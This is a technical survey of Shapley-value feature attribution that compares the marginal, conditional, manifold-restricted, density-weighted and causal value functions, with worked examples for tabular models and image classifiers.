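The right side is the marginal value function. The absent inputs keep their dependence on one another, so the argument supports drawing whole rows of data instead of each feature separately. The argument also implies that better estimates of the conditional expectation, such as those of Aas and colleagues, bring an explanation closer to the wrong target.

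### A feature that the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues support their argument with an example in which the conditional rule gives credit to a feature that the model does not use. It is the case of the two pixels that are always equal, with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The payoffs for the input (1, 1) are as follows:

| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
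| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values of x₂ are

$$\text{marginal: }\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0\qquad\text{conditional: }\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

Under the conditional rule, x₁ also gets 0.25, so the explanation does not show which of the two features the model uses. Under the marginal rule, x₁ gets the full 0.5.

The conditional rule gives x₂ credit because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. This is consistent with the dummy-player axiom, because the axiom concerns payoffs and x₂ raises one payoff from 0.5 to 1. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi had already made the same objection to the conditional rule and proposed a stricter axiom. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a feature must get zero credit if changing it never changes the model's output. The marginal rule satisfies this axiom, but the conditional rule does not.

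Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict whether a person would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index but still counted it as a feature when explaining the model. The marginal rule gave it no credit, while the conditional rule gave it some and reduced the relative importance of the other features. They suggest that if a lender removes ethnicity from its data, for example, the conditional value of ethnicity could expose a model's reliance on other features that reveal it.

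Marginal values also depend on the data. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2. If the first feature is 2 in 90 per cent of the data and the second in 50 per cent, the Shapley values for the input (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.5, although the two features are interchangeable in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because the first feature's value is closer to its average and so does less to make the output unusual. By the same logic, a white pixel would tend to get less credit in a collection of snow scenes than in one of forest scenes.

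### What can a reaction to an impossible input reveal?

The equation follows from the premises, so critics question whether the premises describe what people want from an explanation. Fixing a girl's age at six and drawing her height at random can produce a six-year-old who is 185 cm tall. The model's output for her is a fact about the model, but training did not require that output to be sensible, so it may be no help in explaining why the model gave its answer for the real girl. The same is true of a classifier's output for an image of a fox's head on a kitchen worktop.

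*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which almost every splice is impossible. The dataset contains x₁, x₂ and a third feature that is their product. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3, the third feature has to be 6. When it is absent, the marginal rule takes its value from another row, so the model might receive (2, 3, −1). The paper also describes work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the splices that Kernel SHAP creates, which made the models look fair in the explanations.

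The two equal features can also be used to argue against the marginal rule. The model g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) agrees with f on all real data, but the marginal rule explains the two models very differently. A defender of the rule can accept this, because g does multiply x₁ by 11 and x₂ by −10. Someone who will only ever give the model real inputs has no reason to distinguish g from f, and may prefer a rule that explains them the same way.

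Janzing and colleagues tested only linear functions, so their experiments do not settle the dispute. They took a feature's true attribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Using simulated data and smartphone recordings of people's movements, they compared this with the marginal values from Kernel SHAP and with estimates of the conditional values. The marginal values were closer. But for a linear function, the assumed true attribution is the marginal Shapley value, so Kernel SHAP's results could differ from it only through sampling error.

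Linear functions also avoid the main problem with splices because they have two properties that image networks lack. First, raising one feature by a unit changes the output by the same amount whether or not the new input is possible. Second, the function's outputs on real data determine its outputs everywhere else, unless some features are exact linear combinations of others.

Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment favoured the other side. They based the correct answer on how they had generated the data, which suits a rule that accounts for dependencies in the data. Both groups therefore measured success by a standard that their preferred rule was likely to meet.

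### The model or the data?

Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" illustrates the case for explanations that are true to the model with a bank that rejects loan applicants, who then want to know what to change. The researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they ranked features by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones. This was predictable because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so a feature's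 marginal value is exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when its average replaces it.

Even so, a marginal value does not tell applicants in which direction to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. An applicant with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2. Raising x further would lower the score, though the applicant might take the positive value to mean it would help.

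To illustrate the case for the data, Chen and colleagues imagine a biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of gene activity in patients with leukaemia, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated the drug response as the sum of these 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use a few genes from a correlated group and ignore the others. When they ranked the genes by Shapley value, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did, down to every position. It did better because conditional values also give credit to genes that the lasso ignored but that are correlated with the ones it used.

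The researchers got much the same result by changing the model instead of the rule. They fitted an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and calculated its marginal values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

A developer who wonders whether an image classifier relies on snow wants to know about the model, while a pathologist looking for new signs of a disease wants to know about the data. Chen and colleagues think most explanations should be true to the model, since most aim to explain the model itself. But they used linear models in both experiments, so unrealistic inputs did little harm. For an image network, the marginal rule may describe how the model reacts to composites, which can differ from how it reacts to photographs.

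They also suggest avoiding the choice by rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. For a drawing of a disc, these might be the disc's position, size and brightness. One could then vary each factor without creating an impossible drawing, and the two rules would agree.

### Redundant features

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional rules a catch-22. They object that the marginal rule uses impossible inputs and that conditional values depend on which features one decides to count.

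Suppose a model multiplies two independent binary features, A and B, each with a 50% chance of being 1. For the input (1, 1), both have a conditional Shapley value of 0.375. Now add a feature C that is an exact copy of B, and keep the model's outputs the same. The value of A rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each, so A now appears two and a half times as important as B. Under the marginal rule, C would get zero if the model ignored it, and A and B would stay at 0.375.

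Photographs contain many patches that carry almost the same information, such as two neighbouring patches of clear sky. The conditional Shapley value of a bird in front of that sky can therefore depend on how finely one divides the sky.

Frye and two co-authors proposed using causal knowledge to deal with redundant features. Their asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, then B always comes before C, and C adds nothing. In the example, averaging equally over the three remaining orders gives the copy, C, zero and B 0.333, while A stays at 0.417. A and B do not return to 0.375 each, because B comes before A in two of the three orders. The method also does not satisfy the symmetry axiom, and Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on how much one already knows about the causes.

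### Weighting inputs by their probability

Yeh and colleagues looked for a compromise that considers both the model and the data. They start from a baseline b and multiply the model's output by the probability density p of the input, which is high where data are common and low where they are rare:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,b_{\bar S})$$

If an input is unlike any real data, its density is close to zero, so the model's output for it hardly affects the payoff. Another version averages the payoffs over many baselines.

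Yeh and colleagues prove that only this value function satisfies a list of axioms adapted to cover both the model and the density. One axiom, robustness, applies when the difference between two models, multiplied by the density, is at most ε for every input. Their payoffs may then differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε, so changing a model only where data are rare has little effect on its explanation. The conditional rule violates this axiom because, when the known features are themselves an unusual combination, it averages over only rare inputs, for which the two models may differ greatly.

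The new value function weakens the usual guarantees. A feature is certain to get a value of zero only if neither the model nor the density depends on it. The values also add up to f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b) rather than to the difference between two predictions.

In the example with two equal features and a baseline of (0, 0), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have zero probability, so their payoffs are also zero. The payoff for (1, 1) is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and each feature gets 0.25. The benefit is that the models f and g now have the same explanation, but in f the unused feature gets as much credit as the feature that determines the output.

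Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) object in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that this method explains the product of the model f and the data density p instead of f itself. In their example, the two features are independent standard normals and the model is f(x) = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), so x₁ cancels out of the product. As a result, x₁ gets no credit for any input, although it is the only feature the model uses.

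The new method resisted manipulation in an experiment with census data. Yeh and colleagues trained a network whose income predictions depended on sex, then retrained it so that sex had the opposite effect on unrealistic inputs. The original and retrained networks made the same prediction for over 99 per cent of the test data. After the retraining, the importance of sex fell sharply and became negative under the baseline and marginal rules. It fell by more than half in two estimates of the conditional values, but only slightly with the new method. For one of the conditional estimates, the researchers also altered the surrogate, so that result shows a weakness of the estimator more than of the conditional rule.

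They also explained a classifier for 50 kinds of ImageNet photographs. The new maps highlighted smaller regions, such as an alligator's head instead of its whole body. The researchers suggest that these maps highlight pixels that affect both the prediction and the image's probability density. A bright region may therefore partly show what makes the photograph look realistic.

One test removed the highest-ranked pixels from 50 photographs and compared the methods by the area under the deletion curve, where smaller is better. The baseline rule and the new method each did best on the quantity they were designed to explain. For the model's output, the baseline rule had an area of 0.504, against 0.549 for the new method and 0.556 for the conditional rule. For the output multiplied by the density, the new method had an area of 0.207, against 0.27 for the baseline rule and 0.348 for the conditional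 rule.

### Discarding unrealistic splices

Taufiq and colleagues propose a different compromise, ManifoldShap. Blöbaum and Minorics had defended the marginal rule in 2019, and they still think that an explanation should measure the effect of setting features. But they now want to exclude inputs that lie outside the data manifold. If Z is a region of realistic inputs, the value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\;X\in Z\bigr]$$

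The simplest version creates the same splices as the marginal rule, discards those outside Z, and averages the model's outputs for the rest. Z can be the region where the density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the data, such as 99.9 per cent. In practice, a second classifier decides whether a splice is in Z.

The model's outputs outside Z don't affect the explanation. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, so do their payoffs. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output in Z. But an unused feature can receive credit again, because discarding splices makes the absent features depend on the known ones.

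To see how much the choice of region matters, suppose the two binary features are equal in 90 per cent of the data rather than all of it. The model is still f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the input is (1, 1).

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ManifoldShap, with all four inputs in Z | 0.5 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, with only (0, 0) and (1, 1) in Z | 0.25 | 0.25 |

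With the smaller region, the unused feature gets even more credit than under the conditional rule. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a larger region brings the values closer to the effect of setting features but makes the explanation depend on more unusual inputs.

In their experiment, two normally distributed features had a correlation of 0.85 and the model used only the first. Across 500 inputs, ManifoldShap gave the unused feature the larger share for 4 per cent, compared with more than 30 per cent for the conditional rule, about 20 per cent for the averaged version of Yeh and colleagues' method, and none for the marginal rule. The researchers then changed the model only outside a region containing 99.9 per cent of the data. The error on test data stayed at zero, but the marginal rule now gave the second feature the larger share for more than half of the inputs. As in the 2019 experiments,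 the comparison on the original model assumes that an unused feature should get zero, which the conditional rule is not designed to do.

ManifoldShap would be hard to apply to photographs because few splices are realistic, as in the toy image of paired pixels. A larger region would include more splices, but many would only roughly resemble photographs.

### Causes in the real world

Janzing and colleagues deliberately ignore causes outside the program. Other methods include them, so that setting a girl's age also changes her expected height. *Causal Shapley Values* describes one that explains the model's output. Another, do-Shapley, measures the effect on the real outcome.

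*cc-Shapley* addresses a different mistake, which can occur when one feature changes the meaning of another. In its main example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes after the patient has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. With the example's numbers, a reading of 135 means a 66 per cent probability of diabetes if the patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only 0.3 per cent if he ate 100 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Carbohydrates therefore tend to get negative conditional Shapley values when the patient eats a lot of them, and someone could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

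To avoid this, *cc-Shapley* treats the feature of interest as observed but sets the other known features by intervention. With Y as the real outcome, feature j contributes the following amount when it joins S:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(S)\bigr]$$

The method averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose reading, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast then provides no information about diabetes and gets zero credit, while glucose keeps its credit. The method gives up symmetry between the features, and its values generally do not add up to the change in the prediction. Do-Shapley gives both features zero credit because neither causes diabetes.

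An attribution of zero is sensible for breakfast as a sign of diabetes, but it does not describe how a model works. A good model would use breakfast size to correct the glucose reading, so changing that input would change the prediction. *cc-Shapley* is designed to describe the process that produced the data and ignores the details of any particular model.

Image classification resembles the diabetes test, because the animal causes the pixels. Editing a photograph does not change which animal stood in front of the camera, so do-Shapley would give every pixel zero. *cc-Shapley* is also unsuitable for raw pixels, because its causal graph needs variables with a fixed meaning, and the same pixel may show fur in one photograph and snow in the next. To use it, one would first have to find variables such as the animal's species, its pose and the background.

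### Which question does each rule answer?

For an image classifier, the value functions answer different questions about a region of a photograph.

| Value function | Question |
|---|---|
| Marginal | How much does the output change, on average, when we add the region to composites of this photograph and random others? |
| Baseline | How much does the output change, on average, when we uncover the region in a partly hidden photograph? |
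| Conditional | How much does seeing the region change the output that we expect for the whole photograph? |
| Yeh and colleagues | How much does the region change the output multiplied by the density of the image? |
| ManifoldShap | How much does the output change, on average, if we count only realistic composites? |

Suppose a classifier recognises Arctic foxes only by their heads, but almost every fox in the data stands in snow. The conditional rule gives the snow credit, because snow makes it more likely that the rest of the photograph contains a fox's head. This map correctly shows that snow helps predict the classifier's output, but it could mislead a developer who wants to know whether the classifier would recognise a fox on grass. The marginal rule uses composites of different photographs, and it gives the snow no credit if the classifier ignores snow in those too. But if patches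 of snow beside pieces of other photographs confuse the classifier, the marginal map can also mislead.

The training data may not include a fox on grass, but someone could photograph one, so the classifier's answer to such a picture matters. Half a fox joined to a kitchen worktop is unlikely to reach the classifier unless someone edits a photograph or runs explanation software. Testing the classifier on that composite is reasonable if we want to know how it responds to arbitrary changes in its input, for example because we expect an attack. But it is a mistake to use the response to explain a prediction on a real photograph without evidence that the classifier handles both kinds of picture the same way.

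## When is the assumption acceptable in models with few features?

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* that the independence assumption is "generally valid in low-dimensional models" but often gives incorrect explanations when a network has many features. They test their own method only on radar images, so their experiments provide no evidence about models with few features. Features can depend on one another even when there are few of them, but having few makes it easier to find out how they do and whether this matters for a particular model.

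### Why the number of features is a poor guide

The assumption can fail with only two features, as in the linear example with a correlation of 0.8. Frye and colleagues found a large effect in real data with eight features. They trained a neural network to predict whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, was older or younger than the median, using measurements that included three lengths and four weights. Longer abalones tend to be heavier, so mixing measurements from two animals often describes one that could not exist.

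Averaging a feature's Shapley values for the correct class over the data should give its share of the network's accuracy. Under the marginal rule, one feature had a large negative share, as if the network would do better without it. The conditional shares were all positive.

They also measured how well, on average over random coalitions, the payoffs v(S) predicted the model's output for the complete input. The conditional figures come from a surrogate.

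| Data | Features | Marginal error | Conditional error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 0.0647 | 0.0200 | 3.2 |
| Drug use | 10 | 0.0634 | 0.0441 | 1.4 |
| Census | 13 | 0.0344 | 0.0250 | 1.4 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 0.0448 | 0.0121 | 3.7 |

The conditional expectation minimises this error by definition, so it had to do better. But its advantage is nearly as large for eight measurements of a snail as for 784 pixels, and much larger than for 13 facts about a person.

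The assumption can also be acceptable in models with many features, because the two rules agree for any number of independent features. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino reported an experiment with 50 features. They generated tables of 50,000 rows in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model, ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods, and compared the top ten with the ranking implied by the true weights. Over 500 runs, the rank correlation was close to 1 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values.

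The median absolute correlation between features was only about 0.20, but 50 features form 1,225 pairs, so about 600 pairs had stronger correlations. The experiment therefore does not show that a correlation of 0.20 is harmful in a model with three features.

It also does not show how much of the fall came from the explanations. Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the weights that generated the data, not with the behaviour of the fitted models. A random forest may rely on a feature with zero weight because that feature is correlated with one that has a large weight. An accurate explanation of that forest would then differ from the weights. Comparing each explanation with the fitted model would separate errors in the explanation from differences between the model and the weights, at least for linear regression, whose coefficients are known.

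### How the error grows with correlation

Aas and colleagues measured the error in simulations with three and ten features. In the simplest simulation, the outcome was the sum of three normally distributed features plus a little noise, and each pair had the same correlation ρ. They fitted a linear regression to 2,000 points and compared Kernel SHAP's values with the exact conditional values. Kernel SHAP worked well for independent features, but every method that estimated the dependence between features did better once ρ exceeded 0.05.

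A method can be worse than its rivals and still be accurate enough. The size of the error in this simulation follows from a short calculation, if we assume that the regression recovers the true coefficients of 1. The marginal value of a feature is then its own value x_i, and the average absolute difference from the conditional value is

$$\frac13\left(2\rho+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\right)\sqrt{\frac{3(1-\rho)}{\pi}}$$

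The average size of a marginal value is 0.80, which gives the percentages below.

| Correlation | Average difference | Share of average marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 29% |
| 0.98 | 0.11 | 14% |

The difference shrinks at high correlations because the three features become almost equal and have equal coefficients, so both rules give them similar shares. In the earlier example, with two features and coefficients of 2 and 1, the difference peaks at about 0.43 for a correlation of 0.83 and falls only to about 0.40 when the correlation is close to 1.

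The results were similar when Aas and colleagues replaced the straight lines with step functions and the regression with boosted decision trees. In their hardest simulation, ten features had skewed distributions and tended to be large together. The average error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 1.181 for Tree SHAP, compared with 0.199 for the best conditional method.

All these errors are distances from the conditional values, so someone who wants the marginal values would not count them as errors, particularly for the linear model, where unrealistic inputs cause no problems. The simulations show when the choice between the rules matters, but not which rule to choose.

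### Conditions that make the marginal rule acceptable

The two rules give the same values if the features are independent, and similar values if they are weakly dependent. If the features are strongly dependent, the marginal values can still describe the model soundly when the model is additive or the training data cover the splices. Treating dependent features as a single player can also remove the disagreement between the rules.

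#### Independence by design

Features are sometimes independent by design. If an engineer tests all 36 combinations of three temperatures, four pressures and three materials equally often, the three features are mutually independent. For any model trained on the results, the marginal and conditional Shapley values are then equal.

Later steps can undo this independence. If the engineer discards failed tests, and most failures happened at high temperature and high pressure, temperature and pressure are no longer independent in the remaining data. Recoding can have the same effect. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021) discusses the common practice of turning a variable with K categories into K − 1 yes/no columns, at most one of which can be "yes". If the materials are steel, copper and glass, a splice can describe a part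 that is both steel and copper.

#### An additive model

An additive model applies a separate function to each feature and sums the results:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

Under the marginal rule, an absent feature contributes the average of its own function. When feature i joins a coalition, its actual contribution replaces that average, and nothing else changes:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$$

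The right side is the same for every coalition, so it is the Shapley value. The derivation does not assume the features are independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated. The splices are harmless because each function receives only one feature, whose value comes from real data.

Linear regression is additive, and so is a sum of decision trees that each split on only one feature. Logistic regression is additive in its log odds but not in its probabilities. Adding 2 to the log odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to 88 per cent, but raises 88 per cent to only 98 per cent. The formula therefore holds for logistic regression only when explaining the log odds.

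The values are exact for the fitted model, but that model may be partly arbitrary. If two columns are nearly identical, training may hardly determine how the model splits the weight between them, as with the two equal pixels.

#### Weak dependence

If the features are only slightly dependent, the two rules can differ only by a limited amount. This holds for a model whose output lies between 0 and 1 if, for every coalition, the distribution of the absent features given the known ones is within a total variation distance ε of their overall distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

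The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can then differ by at most ε between the two distributions, so each payoff v(S) differs by at most ε. A feature's contribution is the difference between two payoffs, so it changes by at most 2ε. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions, with weights that sum to 1, so

$$\bigl|\phi_i^{\text{marginal}}-\phi_i^{\text{conditional}}\bigr|\le 2\varepsilon$$

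The rules always agree on the empty and full coalitions, so a tighter limit is 2ε(1 − 1/n), which is ε for two features and 1.8ε for ten.

For two standard normal features, if the known one is one standard deviation above its mean, the distance is about 0.02 for a correlation of 0.05, 0.08 for 0.2 and 0.43 for 0.8. The distance is larger for more extreme values, so one has to check it for the input being explained. A limit of 0.08 is good enough for a feature with a Shapley value of 0.5, but not for one with a value of 0.05. Even a correlation of zero does not guarantee a small distance. For example, a standard normal feature is uncorrelated with its square but completely determines it.

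Small dependencies can also add up. If two fair yes/no features agree 55 per cent of the time, learning one changes each probability for the other by 0.05. With 25 such pairs and one feature known in each, the total variation distance between the conditional and marginal distributions of the 25 absent features is about 0.20. Weak dependence between pairs is therefore more reassuring in a small model than in a large one.

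#### Training data that cover the splices

Correlated features can still occur in every combination. If two yes/no features agree in 90 per cent of 10,000 training rows, they disagree in about 1,000. The training data then include the combinations that splicing creates, and one can measure the model's accuracy on them. If the model is accurate there, the marginal values describe behaviour it learned rather than its outputs on inputs unlike the training data.

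The marginal values may still be a poor guide to the data. Frye and colleagues show this with two yes/no features, which they compare to disease severity and treatment intensity. Severe cases tend to get more treatment and have a higher death rate, but for a given severity, treatment slightly lowers the death rate. A decision tree matched the data exactly, yet the marginal rule gave treatment a negative share of the tree's accuracy.

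In an example with invented numbers, half of the patients are severe cases (s = 1), half get intensive treatment (t = 1), and s and t are equal for 90 per cent of patients. The model correctly predicts a death rate of 0.2 + 0.7s − 0.1t. Treatment's share of the accuracy, calculated as Frye and colleagues do, is −0.023 under the marginal rule and 0.054 under the conditional one. The marginal share is negative because treatment lowers the predicted death rate, while most treated patients are severe cases with a high death rate. Removing the treatment column because of this negative share would make the model worse.

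But the conditional rule can also mislead. For a severe case with intensive treatment, it gives treatment a value of +0.11, because treatment is a sign of severity. A doctor might conclude that treatment raises the model's predicted risk of death. The marginal value is −0.05, which has the right sign for treatment's effect. The marginal values describe the model correctly because it is additive and the data cover all four combinations. However, they do not measure how much information each feature gives about the outcome.

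#### Dependent features as one player

If we can divide the features into groups that are independent of one another, we can treat each group as a single player in the Shapley formula. Each coalition then contains either all of a group's features or none. The features in a coalition are therefore independent of those outside it, so the two rules agree.

The software must draw all of a group's absent values from the same row. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns that drawing every feature separately makes unrealistic inputs more common. Analysts in its study still rated the explanations from separate draws the clearest, so a clear explanation is not evidence that the independence assumption holds.

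A group's value generally differs from the sum of its members' separate values. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies A and B, the conditional values of B and its copy add up to 0.333. If B and its copy are treated as one player, that player and A each get 0.375, the same values B and A had before the copy was added.

Amoukou and colleagues compared summing the Shapley values of a variable's columns with treating the variable as one player, using a random forest that predicted income from four categorical variables in census data. The two methods ranked the variables differently in 10 per cent of comparisons across 5,000 people.

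Summing the Shapley values afterwards also leaves the spliced inputs in the calculation. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. Kernel SHAP and the conditional estimates largely agreed on features that were almost independent of the rest. The researchers then sorted the features into 12 groups by rank correlation and added up the values in each group. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most according to the conditional estimates lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

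Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting explanations for groups of features, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, though they note that defining the groups can be a research task. A grouped explanation also doesn't show which feature within a group mattered.

### Checking a small model

One can check these conditions when a model has few features. If we divide each feature's range into five intervals, three features give 125 combinations, and a table of 50,000 rows averages 400 rows per combination. Ten features give almost 10 million combinations, so most would contain no rows.

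Ten yes/no features have only 1,024 combinations, few enough to estimate conditional distributions directly. Frye and colleagues did this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. To fill in absent features, they picked a random person from the test data who matched on all the known features. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and used these forests' accuracy as payoffs. The Shapley values from these payoffs agreed with the conditional values of the original forest, which supports using conditional values to find the features that best predict an outcome.

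Continuous features are harder, because exact matches are rare. Aas and colleagues gave more weight to rows that were close to the known values. This worked very well when up to about three features were known, but methods that assumed a particular form for the distribution did better when more were known. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that includes many such estimators and an option that assumes independence, so users can compare the results. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates the conditional payoffs with models pretrained to make predictions from tables.

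A practical check has five steps:

1. Decide whether the explanation should describe the model's response or the information in the features. For the second purpose, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the extrapolation caused by marginal sampling a genuine cost.
2. List the combinations that splicing can create from the input, and count the training rows that resemble each one.
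3. For each coalition, compare the distribution of the absent features given the known ones with their overall distribution.
4. Group features that are strongly dependent or that form impossible combinations.
5. Calculate the values under both rules and see whether the difference would change the conclusion.

A hypothetical lender has records of 1,000 borrowers. Of these, 400 do not own a home, 200 own one without a mortgage, and 400 own one with a mortgage. Nobody has a mortgage without a home. The lender randomly gave half of each group a high interest rate and the other half a low one. At the low rate, the model predicts a default risk of 0.30 for people without a home, 0.10 for owners without a mortgage and 0.20 for owners with one. The high rate adds 0.10 to each prediction. We want to explain the prediction of 0.30 for a borrower with a home, a mortgage and the high rate.

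A problem arises in the second step when the mortgage is known and home ownership is filled in from the donors. Since 40 per cent of the donors have no home, some splices describe someone with a mortgage but no home. The data do not determine a model's output for such a person, so two models that agree on all 1,000 borrowers might predict 0.90 and 0.10 at the low rate. In the third step, learning that someone has a mortgage raises the probability that they own a home from 0.6 to 1, a distance of 0.4. The interest rate is independent of both mortgage and home ownership.

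| Calculation | Home | Mortgage | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, model with 0.90 | −0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Marginal, model with 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Conditional, either model | −0.027 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Home and mortgage as one player, either model and rule | −0.02 together | | 0.05 |

The interest rate's Shapley value is the same throughout, so the lender can report it with confidence. The first model's large Shapley values for home and mortgage come from a borrower who could not exist. Grouping these two features removes that borrower from the calculation.

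A real random assignment would rarely split every group exactly in half. If 196 people without a home, 96 owners without a mortgage and 208 owners with one got the high rate, ε would be 0.02 for the two players. The marginal and conditional values could then differ by at most 0.02, and the actual difference is 0.001.

### Can independent features still give misleading values?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They consider only a uniform distribution, in which every combination of feature values is equally likely. The features are therefore independent, and the marginal and conditional rules agree.

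A later paper from the same group, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, includes an example with two features that can each be 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the model outputs 1. If x₁ is 0, it outputs 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. The payoffs for the input (1, 1) are 0.75 with no known features, 1 with only x₁, 1.25 with only x₂, and 1 with both. The Shapley values are

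$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

Because x₁ is 1, the output is the same whatever the value of x₂, yet x₂ gets all the credit. In another example, with three features, the only feature that matters for the prediction again gets a Shapley value of zero, while the other two get 0.083 and −0.5.

Every combination of feature values is possible here, so unrealistic inputs do not cause these results. In the two-feature example, x₁ raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero. The axioms guarantee a Shapley value of zero for any feature the model never uses, but a feature the model does use can also get zero. The values can therefore mislead someone who uses them to find the features that determine the prediction, though not someone who reads them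 as shares of the difference from the average prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but base the value function on which sets of features guarantee the prediction. If a set is worth 1 when it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. These values identify the feature that fixes the output, but they no longer explain why the output is 0.25 above average.

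## Which methods avoid unrealistic images, and at what cost?

The methods that work for a model with few features are impractical for photographs. No dataset contains a hundred pictures with exactly the same half of a fox, so researchers can't look up what the other half usually shows. Discarding unrealistic spliced images, as ManifoldShap does, would leave almost nothing to average. Some methods therefore use a model trained to fill in the missing parts realistically, and others use one trained to make predictions without them. A few fill in the missing parts in the usual way but change which parts of the picture count as features.

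### Filling the gaps with a generator

A generative model can fill in missing pixels with plausible content instead of a baseline's grey square. To estimate v(S), one generates several completed pictures from the known pixels, runs the classifier on each and averages the outputs. If the completions are as varied as real pictures with the same known pixels, this average approaches the conditional value function.

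Frye and colleagues built their generator from a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over a short list of hidden variables z, and the decoder turns values of these variables back into an image. An ordinary encoder needs the complete image, so they added a masked encoder, which receives the known pixels and the value −1 in place of each missing one. To complete a partial digit, the generator draws hidden variables from the masked encoder's distribution and passes them to the decoder. Different draws can complete a lone vertical stroke as a 1, a 4 or a 9.

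For a training image x and its known pixels x_S, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,r(z|x_S)\bigr)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

Here q is the encoder, p(x|z) the decoder and r the masked encoder. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term trains the decoder to reproduce the image. The second brings the masked encoder's distribution closer to the one based on the complete image. The last, with an adjustable weight β, keeps the hidden variables close to a standard distribution p(z), so that similar lists of variables give similar images.

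This decoder draws each pixel independently given the hidden variables, so any dependence between pixels has to come from those variables. The digit model had only 16, which may be enough for pen strokes but is probably too few for fur.

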